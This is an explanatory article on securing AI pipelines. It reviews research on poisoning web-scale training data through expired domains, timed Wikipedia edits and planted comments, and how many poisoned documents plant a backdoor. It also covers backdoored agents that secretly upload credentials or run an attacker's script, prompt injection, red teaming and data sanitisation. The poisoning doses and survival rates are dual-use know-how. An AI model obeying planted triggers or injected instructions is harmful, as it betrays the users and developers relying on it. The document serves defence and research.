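# Securing AI pipelines: cleaning training data, scanning plugins and red teaming before release

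## The parts of an AI pipeline and where outsiders can tamper with it

An AI pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data, through training, packaging and testing, to deploying an AI system with its add-ons. People the developer has never met write the web pages, the software libraries and many of the add-ons that go into it, and any of them can insert something harmful. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes effective attacks on every phase, from design to deployment. Defenders check what comes in and also test the finished system by attacking it themselves before somebody else does.

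Most of the systems discussed here are built on language models, programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Many now work as agents, which means the model can use tools to do things like run commands or send messages. Tampering with an agent can do more harm than tampering with a chatbot, because an agent can delete files as well as give bad answers.

### One coding assistant, from web crawl to release

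Imagine a company that builds a coding assistant, an agent that reads a customer's code, answers questions about it and makes changes on request.

The company begins with collection. It downloads billions of web pages, a large amount of public source code and the forum threads in which programmers help one another. Anyone who can publish a page or open a free account on a code-hosting site can add to this heap, with no break-in at all. Someone who buys a lapsed web domain gets the benefit of an address that the crawler (the program that follows links and saves pages) already visits. Collection is therefore the cheapest place for poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might, for example, publish a batch of tutorials that all recommend one obscure software library under the attacker's control, in the hope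 that the assistant will recommend it too. (How many tutorials that takes is a question of its own; it may be far fewer than the size of the crawl suggests.)

Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. For example, the assistant might write sound code for everybody except one bank, and leave out a password check whenever that bank's name appears in the code. A trigger can also be a pattern or a string of invisible characters. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in a comment on agents in federal agencies that any public submission or contractor document could contain a trigger.

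Next, the company filters the data, removing duplicates, spam and text that a small scoring model rates as poor. Outsiders also supply some of the filtering tools, since blocklists and scoring models are often free downloads. An attacker would need access to the maintainer's account to change one of these tools, but could more easily study a published filter and write pages that pass it.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the text that passed the filter. Hardly any new text enters at this stage, but the company uses open-source training libraries and may rent the chips they run on from a cloud provider. To tamper with pretraining, an attacker needs control of a library's source code or an account on the training machines. Getting either is much harder than publishing a web page.

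Post-training uses smaller, selected datasets to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Contractors write sample conversations, other models generate programming exercises, and users' ratings of earlier answers may be added. Each contractor and each user who rates answers can therefore influence a small part of the training data, and one item makes up a larger share of a small dataset than of a web crawl. A company that cannot afford pretraining starts with someone else's model and inherits the effects of any tampering in that model's pipeline.

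The trained model consists of weights, many billions of numbers, which the company saves to a file. Some file formats can also hold code that runs when someone opens the file. To tamper with the file, an attacker needs write access to the company's storage or to its account on a registry, a public site where people download plugins, packages or models. An attacker without either can upload a lookalike under a similar name, which people may download by mistake.

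The company or its customer then adds plugins. A plugin is a third-party add-on that gives an AI system new instructions, tools or code, such as a download that lets the assistant read a team's bug tracker. Some plugins are skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a task. Others are MCP servers, programs that provide tools to an AI system through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Anyone with an account can publish a plugin on an open registry, and criminals have already run malware campaigns this way. A harmless plugin can also become harmful later if its author updates it.

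Testing before release includes red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an adversary does. The company might pay a team of outsiders to spend two weeks trying to make the assistant leak a customer's password. Some developers have a legal duty to run tests of this kind. The outside testers get access to an unreleased model, and the public test questions they use may already be in the crawled training data, in which case the model has been trained on the answers. An attacker who planted a backdoor months earlier needs no access at this stage, because the backdoor stays hidden as long as nobody tries the trigger.

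After deployment, the assistant still reads outside material, including customers' code, bug reports, documentation and web pages. Anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it can attempt indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in that text, for example in a code comment, so that the assistant obeys them.

### Kinds of attacker access

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, and list six capabilities. They wrote the list for predictive systems, which classify or forecast instead of writing text, but it fits the assistant well enough. The name "testing data" is confusing because it covers any input to the finished model, in tests or in use. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example.

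| Capability | What it means | In the assistant's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes some training examples | Publishing code that the crawler collects |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels on planted examples | A contractor submits exercises, but other people grade them |
| Model control | The attacker changes the weights | Overwriting the stored model file |
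| Source code control | The attacker changes the training program or a library it uses | Slipping a change into an open-source training library |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes what the finished model receives | Hiding text in a bug report |
| Query access | The attacker sends requests and sees the answers | Buying a subscription |

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, since someone has to poison the training data and later supply the trigger. Supplying the trigger can be easy, because a coding assistant reads bug reports from anybody, and in the bank example the victim supplies it unknowingly. An attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when a developer outsources training.

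An attack depends on what the attacker knows as well as what they can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings, and in a hard test its defences too. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the normal user interface. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it because it gives them the worst case. A filter that works only while its rules are secret may fail once they are published.

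### Three problems that need different checks

It is easy to lump together three problems that share little except the pipeline they occur in.

Some harmful material enters training data by accident. Programmers publish code with working passwords left in it, forums contain people's home addresses, and a crawl of the open web may collect illegal images. Nobody has disguised this material, so a developer can often search for it by its known features, such as the recognisable formats of access keys. This search is part of data sanitisation, which means checking a dataset and removing or rewriting material that is illegal, secret, dangerous or planted.

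Poisoned data is harder to find because attackers design it to pass inspection. A planted tutorial can be polite, legal and correct in nearly every line, yet a model can learn harmful behaviour from many like it. Reading documents one at a time may therefore miss the problem. Defenders also have to check provenance (the record of where data or software came from and whether it has changed since), look for odd patterns across the whole dataset, and test the trained model for unintended behaviour.

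Other attacks target the machine that runs the model. A model file can contain malicious code, or a plugin can include written instructions for the agent to send out a customer's access keys. These attacks work even if the training data is clean. The harmful code or action that such an attack delivers is called its payload. Defenders can use more methods from ordinary security here. They can scan the file before opening it and run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent can reach.

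None of these checks can replace the others. A malware scan will pass a backdoored model because the file contains only numbers, and a backdoor test will pass a model that behaves normally but whose file installs spyware when opened.

All of them also make mistakes, and one figure isn't enough to describe how many. A scanner is a program that inspects a file or plugin and reports whether it looks malicious. Suppose a scanner checks a registry of 10,000 plugins, 100 of them malicious, and flags 585, of which 90 are malicious.

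- Recall is the share of malicious items that a check catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact malicious: 90 of 585, or about 15%.

If only 10 of the 10,000 plugins are malicious, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision drops below 2%, and somebody has to work through about 500 false alarms to find nine real cases. A buyer therefore learns little from a high recall figure without also knowing the false positive rate and how rare the attack is.

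Red teams report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test prompts on which an attack achieves its goal. The two measures can give very different rates for the same attack. If an attack works on one try in ten and the testers repeat each prompt until it succeeds, the rate is about 10% by attempts and 100% by prompts.

### Why ordinary software security covers only part of this

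Much of securing an AI pipeline is still ordinary security. If a company leaves its model storage open to the internet, an attacker needs no knowledge of AI to exploit it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) call traditional security models essential but add that they do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens.

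Tampering is harder to find in a model's weights than in ordinary source code. A reviewer can, in principle, read a normal program's code and find the line that sends passwords abroad. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can reliably tell from reading them what the model will do with a given input. A digital signature can prove that a model file is the one the developer saved, but not that it was clean when the developer saved it. Reviewers therefore have to rely on testing, though no test covers every input.

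Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where a scheme can often be proved secure under stated conditions. They add that theoretical results setting limits on common defences have begun to appear. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and cited it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously.

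An agent may also treat any text it reads as an instruction. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form. Programmers stop it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and any part of it may steer the model's behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, an opinion piece, argues that prompt injection exploits what the model is meant to do, that a complete fix is therefore unlikely, and that defenders can offer only statistical assurance. The claim that a complete fix is unlikely is a judgement rather than a research finding, but anyone planning a deployment would be wise to assume it.

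The same property makes it harder to respond to an attack. NIST gathered more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss incidents involving AI, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists their findings. Conventional monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services. Investigators may also fail to reproduce what happened, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

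### History and shared vocabularies

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks were on security software. In 2006 they targeted programs that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 they targeted spam filters. Backdoors began with image classifiers. In 2017 a group at New York University trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally except that it misclassified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a small sticker on it. Red teaming is older and comes from the military. In Cold War exercises a "red" team of American officers played the Soviet side, and by the early 1970s the US Air Force had specialists who tested the security of computer systems like its own by breaking into them.

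People in machine learning and people in computer security often use different words for the same attack, and three organizations publish vocabularies to reduce the confusion.

NIST's definitions are the most precise. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, numbered AI 100-2, groups attacks by what they break: availability (the system stops working properly), integrity (it does what the attacker wants), privacy (it leaks something) and, for systems that generate text or images, misuse (someone gets round the limits on harmful use). Each attack has a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. Hamin and colleagues (2026) have drafted a successor under the same title, numbered SP 2400-102, and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December 2026. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. It uses "SI",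 for super intelligence, where the older text has "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 prescribed the term for federal agencies, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains. The 2025 edition remains the final text until NIST finishes the draft.

OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, writes for application developers deciding what to fix first. OWASP (2026) published its current Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means an agent has more tools and permissions than it should. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that supply chain risks and data and model poisoning are also on the list. The categories are the same as in 2025, but eight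 changed places, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP says it drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion this time, which should make the ranking less subjective. A separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers agents.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It divides an attack into tactics, such as gaining initial access, and lists techniques under each tactic, such as publishing a poisoned dataset. Red teams use it to plan exercises, and investigators use it to describe what they found. After incidents around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, MITRE (2026) mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and worked out which techniques the attackers relied on. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, and it grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 in May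 2026. Some of that growth reflects a campaign by MITRE and its partner companies to document attacks on agents, so it is a poor measure of how fast attacks are increasing. ATLAS also records how much evidence supports each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) uses the label "feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting.

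## How poisoned text reaches a training set and how much of it is needed

Poisoned text harms a model only if enough of it gets into the training set. To judge how exposed a model is, a developer can estimate the chance that a planted text survives collection and filtering, and the dose, meaning how many planted texts it takes to change the model's behaviour. Researchers studied the dose long before they studied the chance of getting in. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) surveyed the literature in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found a very large number of papers that assumed the attacker could already edit the data.

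### Expired domains and timed edits

Publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later, and by then some of the domains have lapsed. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can put any picture they like under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the user downloads something different from what the publisher saw at the same address.

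In 2023, an attacker could buy enough lapsed domains for $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. New datasets are vulnerable too, because some domains lapse while the images are being collected. That took nearly a year for COYO-700M, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

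To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own machines and found that swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found only a domain dealer whose site returned advertisements. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted checksums, which let downloaders detect changed files.

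To poison a dataset that contains the text itself, such as a copy of Wikipedia, an attacker has to insert the text before the copy is made, because buying a domain later doesn't change the dataset. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will almost never last long enough to be copied. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers regular copies, made by programs that go through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict to the minute when an article would be copied. An edit made just before that moment stays in the copy permanently, even if a moderator removes it from the site right afterwards. Wikipedia could prevent this by copying articles in random order or by holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

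*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern training set, making up 0.067% of the documents in the open corpus Dolma 3, for example. Altering part of it may therefore be too little for an attack that needs a fixed share of the corpus, but a few per cent of Wikipedia is plenty if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents.

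### Comments under web pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how an attacker could poison training data by posting comments under articles and blog posts on thousands of unrelated sites. Spammers have long used programs to fill in comment forms, and the attacker doesn't need to know which pages a developer will collect. Most of the comments won't reach the training set, so the team built a method called HALFLIFE, which estimates how many will by multiplying a comment's chances of surviving each of three stages.

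The team began with 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the text in several open training sets. They found a comment system on 3.4% of the pages. Next they took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with their own, and ran the copies through a program that strips a page down to plain text. About 71.9% of the planted comments came through. (The team posted nothing on live websites.) The filters were much harder to pass. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a filter for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest, which leaves 5.5%. The whole estimate is then:

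0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the stages work out to 0.13%. At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

A program can immediately skip most of the 190,000 pages because they have no comment box. For pages where a comment can be placed, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. Finding places to post them may take longer. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only 23% had a form that people could use without an account, and an attacker who refused to open accounts would have to search more than 800,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider anything from 100,000 to a million pages within reach of automated commenting.

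The filters score whole pages, which seems to help the attacker because a short comment probably does little to change the score of a long page. Pages with the planted comments survived filtering slightly less often than pages with their natural comments (5.5% against 7.2%), but the team does not consider the difference significant. The team also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival hardly improved.

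The estimate could be too high or too low. Site owners filter out spam and delete comments, and the team could not measure those losses because they posted nothing live. They also sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate holds only if a crawler returns after the comment appears. But an attacker who chose well-written English pages would lose far fewer comments to the language and quality filters than one who posted at random. The 5.5% survival rate also applies only to the filters used for Dolma 3. A developer with different filters would need to measure the rate again, and could bring it close to zero by, for instance, using a text extractor that drops comments.

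Advertising networks are not a useful route for poisoned text, although anyone can pay them to place text on thousands of sites without asking the owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the same crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements, and nearly 93% of the slots were still empty. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate document embedded in a frame, which a text extractor working on the main page does not read. About 6% of the slots put text into the page itself, and all of it was either suggested links from Google or stray program code. The experiment covered only advertisements that networks place automatically. A crawler would collect a sponsored article like any other text on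 the page, but the site's owner would have to accept the article first.

### Contractors and users

Nobody has published a similar estimate for post-training data. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could become one of the contractors who supply it, and that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than web poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead assume that post-training data is usually private and safe. Both can be right about different companies. A developer who writes every example in-house faces little risk, much less than one who buys 20,000 sample conversations from a marketplace.

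The stages of HALFLIFE still apply, but with different values. A contractor's work doesn't have to wait for a crawler or pass a web filter. If reviewers read one conversation in ten, a planted one has about a 90% chance of entering the training set unread, compared with 0.13% for a random web page. Users who rate answers have less influence because they can only choose between texts that the model wrote, though researchers have also planted backdoors through poisoned ratings.

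### The dose for a simple backdoor

Until 2025, researchers mostly expressed the amount of poisoned pretraining text as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, large models would be safe in practice, because most attackers couldn't get enough text into a very large corpus to reach 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether success does depend on the percentage.

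They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model's weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

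Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The goal was to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 points already means visibly damaged text.

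The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, causing rises above 200 points, while the models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The effect was about the same even though the smallest model's share was more than 20 times larger. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

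Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model, so Souly and colleagues tried another on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published partly trained versions. They resumed its training with poisoned text that switched from English to German after a trigger. With poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The team suspects that the poison has to appear in a certain number of separate steps, as it would if it came from scattered web pages.

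The AI developer Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, points out in its summary that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned text into the corpus, rather than the number of documents needed. Somebody who could guarantee that one page got in could make that page longer. HALFLIFE and the count of 250 should therefore be read together.

Graf's team borrowed the figure of 250 from Souly's, but the two teams planted very different texts. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it nonsense, while Graf's planted comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent English. The survival rate of 5.5% applies to the fluent comments, and a comment with hundreds of random symbols might well fail the rules on symbols and length. Having a model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training would also remove nearly all the gibberish, though about two thirds of the fluent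 claims survive. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough to plant anything, so the figure of 190,000 pages indicates only the scale of the effort.

### The dose in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and it makes up much of post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of prompts, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smaller dataset and less than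 0.1% of the larger one.

The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant, but it still depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, it rose from 20 to 90 when the team lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. More complicated behaviour also seems to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent with 4 billion parameters so that, from a certain date on, it secretly uploaded the user's credentials while doing its assigned work. They ran the training 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

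Near that boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, and the training curves showed no warning signs. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models uploaded credentials even without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch. Clean data therefore kept the backdoor hidden without preventing it from forming.

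Training on clean data after the poisoning weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language switch faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Examples aimed at the planted behaviour had the strongest effect. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate below 30%, and similar training nearly erased the switch in Pythia. But choosing those examples required knowing that the backdoor involved German, which developers doing real post-training would not know. Other researchers have also found backdoors from fine-tuning that persist through safety training.

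### Planting a command in an agent

Souly's team left open whether pretraining poison could survive realistic post-training and still make a model do something dangerous. Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with poison mixed in. Then, using only clean data, they post-trained each model into an agent that works by typing commands on a computer. The post-training included the usual example conversations, training on preferred answers, and practice on tasks that a program can check.

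The planted behaviour was a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, one memorised command gives them lasting control of what happens on the victim's machine. The team tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type in an ordinary request.

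When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million short documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The rates for single attempts were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-try rate is a fair measure for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, while the single-attempt rate is a better guide to one user's risk. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests. Paths that had never appeared in the poison worked as well as paths that had, so the model had learned the pattern rather than a list.

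These are averages over three training runs, and the runs differed a lot. Results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare string at 4 billion parameters, and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the file path at 1.7 billion.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and part of it made the model issue the command more often. The largest model issued the command on about 30% of the file-path prompts right after pretraining, and on 92% after training on the example conversations. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model can't yet respond in the agent's format. Once it learns the format, it can act on what it learned earlier. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore see a much weaker backdoor than customers will get.

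Hu and colleagues found that poisoned text worked far better when it stated a rule than when it demonstrated the rule, as most earlier attacks had done. Suppose somebody wants an assistant to answer in French whenever a request mentions Mill Street. They could demonstrate the rule with made-up conversations in which a user mentions Mill Street and the assistant answers in French. Or they could state it in passing, for instance with a line in a tourist office newsletter saying that the assistant speaks French to people who ask about Mill Street. For the file path, demonstrations reached 3.2% and statements reached 92.7%. For the rare string, demonstrations reached 0%.

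Their explanation is that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a statement teaches something closer to a fact, which clean conversations never contradict. They didn't test this explanation separately, but even if it is wrong, statements are harder to filter out. Demonstrations look like chat transcripts, which a filter can search for in web text. Statements can take the form of forum answers, manuals or change logs, and a filter that removed all of these would remove much of what makes a coding assistant useful.

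### Count or percentage in larger models

Set side by side, the experiments give very different doses.

| Planted behaviour | Stage and model | Too little | Enough for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Answering in German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | Depends on the learning rate | 50 to 90 examples for over 80% of prompts |
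| Secret upload (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples, in many runs |
| Running a command, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, then clean post-training, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents: 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries | About 500,000 documents: 10.5% |
| Running a command, file path (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, then clean post-training, 4 billion parameters | 250 documents: 0% | About 500,000 documents: 92.7% |

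The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, though news reports and sales material often quote it as if it applied to any backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted their command with 250 documents in five separate runs, and none of the five agents ever issued it. Their documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain much less text than 250 of Souly's. But 2,500 of them come to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's team needed, and in the single run that used this many at 4 billion parameters, the command appeared at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of single attempts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, from August 2026, had already argued that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-theft backdoor in a frontier model,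 meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

It is still unclear whether the command backdoor needs a fixed, if higher, number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare string in the training data for models of all three sizes, each with a different amount of clean text. The success rates in 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. These results fit neither a fixed count, which should give similar rates, nor a fixed percentage, which should give the highest rate for the smallest model, where the poison was least diluted. The 20.8% is also about five times the average for the same size of model with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Each run was done only once, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed so much that chance could explain most of this. The rule may also vary with the kind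 of attack. For backdoors, the evidence favours a count wherever this has been properly tested, while the strength of Phantom Transfer, a different fine-tuning attack, follows the percentage.

The effect of model size is just as uncertain. In Hu's main experiment, every model was trained on the same poisoned corpus, and larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the rate rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take far larger training runs than theirs.

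Graf and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for planted preferences. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the favourable sentence than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1% poison, pretraining raised that share by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After post-training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest kept 2.6, even though the largest model's training text was longer and so contained about 20 times as much poison at the same percentage.

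The two results may be compatible. A backdoor stays inactive during clean post-training because its trigger never appears, so the training doesn't correct the planted response. A general preference has no trigger, and every clean conversation may shift it a little. The teams also used different post-training and different measures, and Graf's largest model was smaller than Hu's middle one. The safest reading is that model size seems to offer no protection against a triggered command, at least up to 4 billion parameters. The finding that preferences fade in larger models shouldn't be extended to triggered backdoors.

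For a developer of a much larger model, whether the comment route is realistic depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the corpus. Suppose the corpus has 10 trillion tokens and, generously to the attacker, that comments could carry poison like Hu's and survive filtering as often as Graf's did. If half a million documents are enough at any size, the attacker needs about 13 million successful comments, which is a huge spam campaign but perhaps not an impossible one. If the attack needs 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker needs over a billion. A gibberish trigger, which takes 250 documents, needs about 6,300.

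Poisoning post-training data doesn't require such a campaign. A contractor who writes 100 examples for a dataset of 100,000 supplies only 0.1% of it, which a reviewer thinking in percentages might accept, but that is more than the 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5-turbo its German backdoor. An easy precaution would be to limit how many examples any one person can contribute without a second reader. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the dataset.

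## Checking where data came from and removing illegal, secret and dangerous content

A developer can limit how many examples one person contributes only if it records who contributed what. It needs similar records for web pages. If the coding assistant starts recommending a suspicious library, the developer will want to know which pages caused this, who published them and when the crawler saved them. This is very hard to work out afterwards, so cleaning a dataset starts with recording its provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from, before anyone looks for bad content.

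### The order of work

1. Record the source of every item: the web address or supplier, the date, and the version of the program that collected it.
2. Save a fixed copy. Everyone who trains on the data should use this copy instead of downloading the pages again, because a page can change hands or content in the meantime.
3. Compute a checksum for every file, store the list of checksums away from the data, and verify the files against it before each use.
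4. Remove duplicates. The developers of Beam, a language model, did this to reduce memorisation, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model is more likely to repeat a text word for word if it has seen it many times.
5. Filter by type of content, with a different tool for each type.
6. Log every removal, with the item's identifier, the rule that caught it and the version of the filter.
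7. Keep the copy, the log and a list of which documents went into which training run for as long as the model is in use.

Illegal images are an exception to the second and last steps. A developer generally may not keep them, even as evidence. The developer should report them and retain only what the law allows.

*AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet by the NSA, CISA, FBI and international partners, covers three risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA recommends the sheet to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the sheet's ten recommendations, beginning with checking that sources are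 trustworthy and accurate and that the data stays intact. A company that buys data from five suppliers can check them all, but one monthly web crawl can cover tens of millions of domains. For web data, it is more realistic to record every source and investigate the ones that cause problems.

### What a checksum can prove

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight characters from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same contents always give the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to produce different contents that match a given value. If a dataset's publisher lists the checksum of every picture, a downloader can repeat the calculation and discard any picture that doesn't match. This catches pictures swapped by an attacker who has bought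 the expired domain that hosted them.

Capitalizing a single letter in a file changes its checksum completely. The checksum will also fail to match if a site recompresses its pictures or updates the year at the bottom of a page, and the program can't distinguish these changes from an attack. Downloaders who reject every mismatch lose more good data each year, but accepting mismatches would leave them with no protection. A fixed copy of the data avoids this problem because nobody has any reason to edit it.

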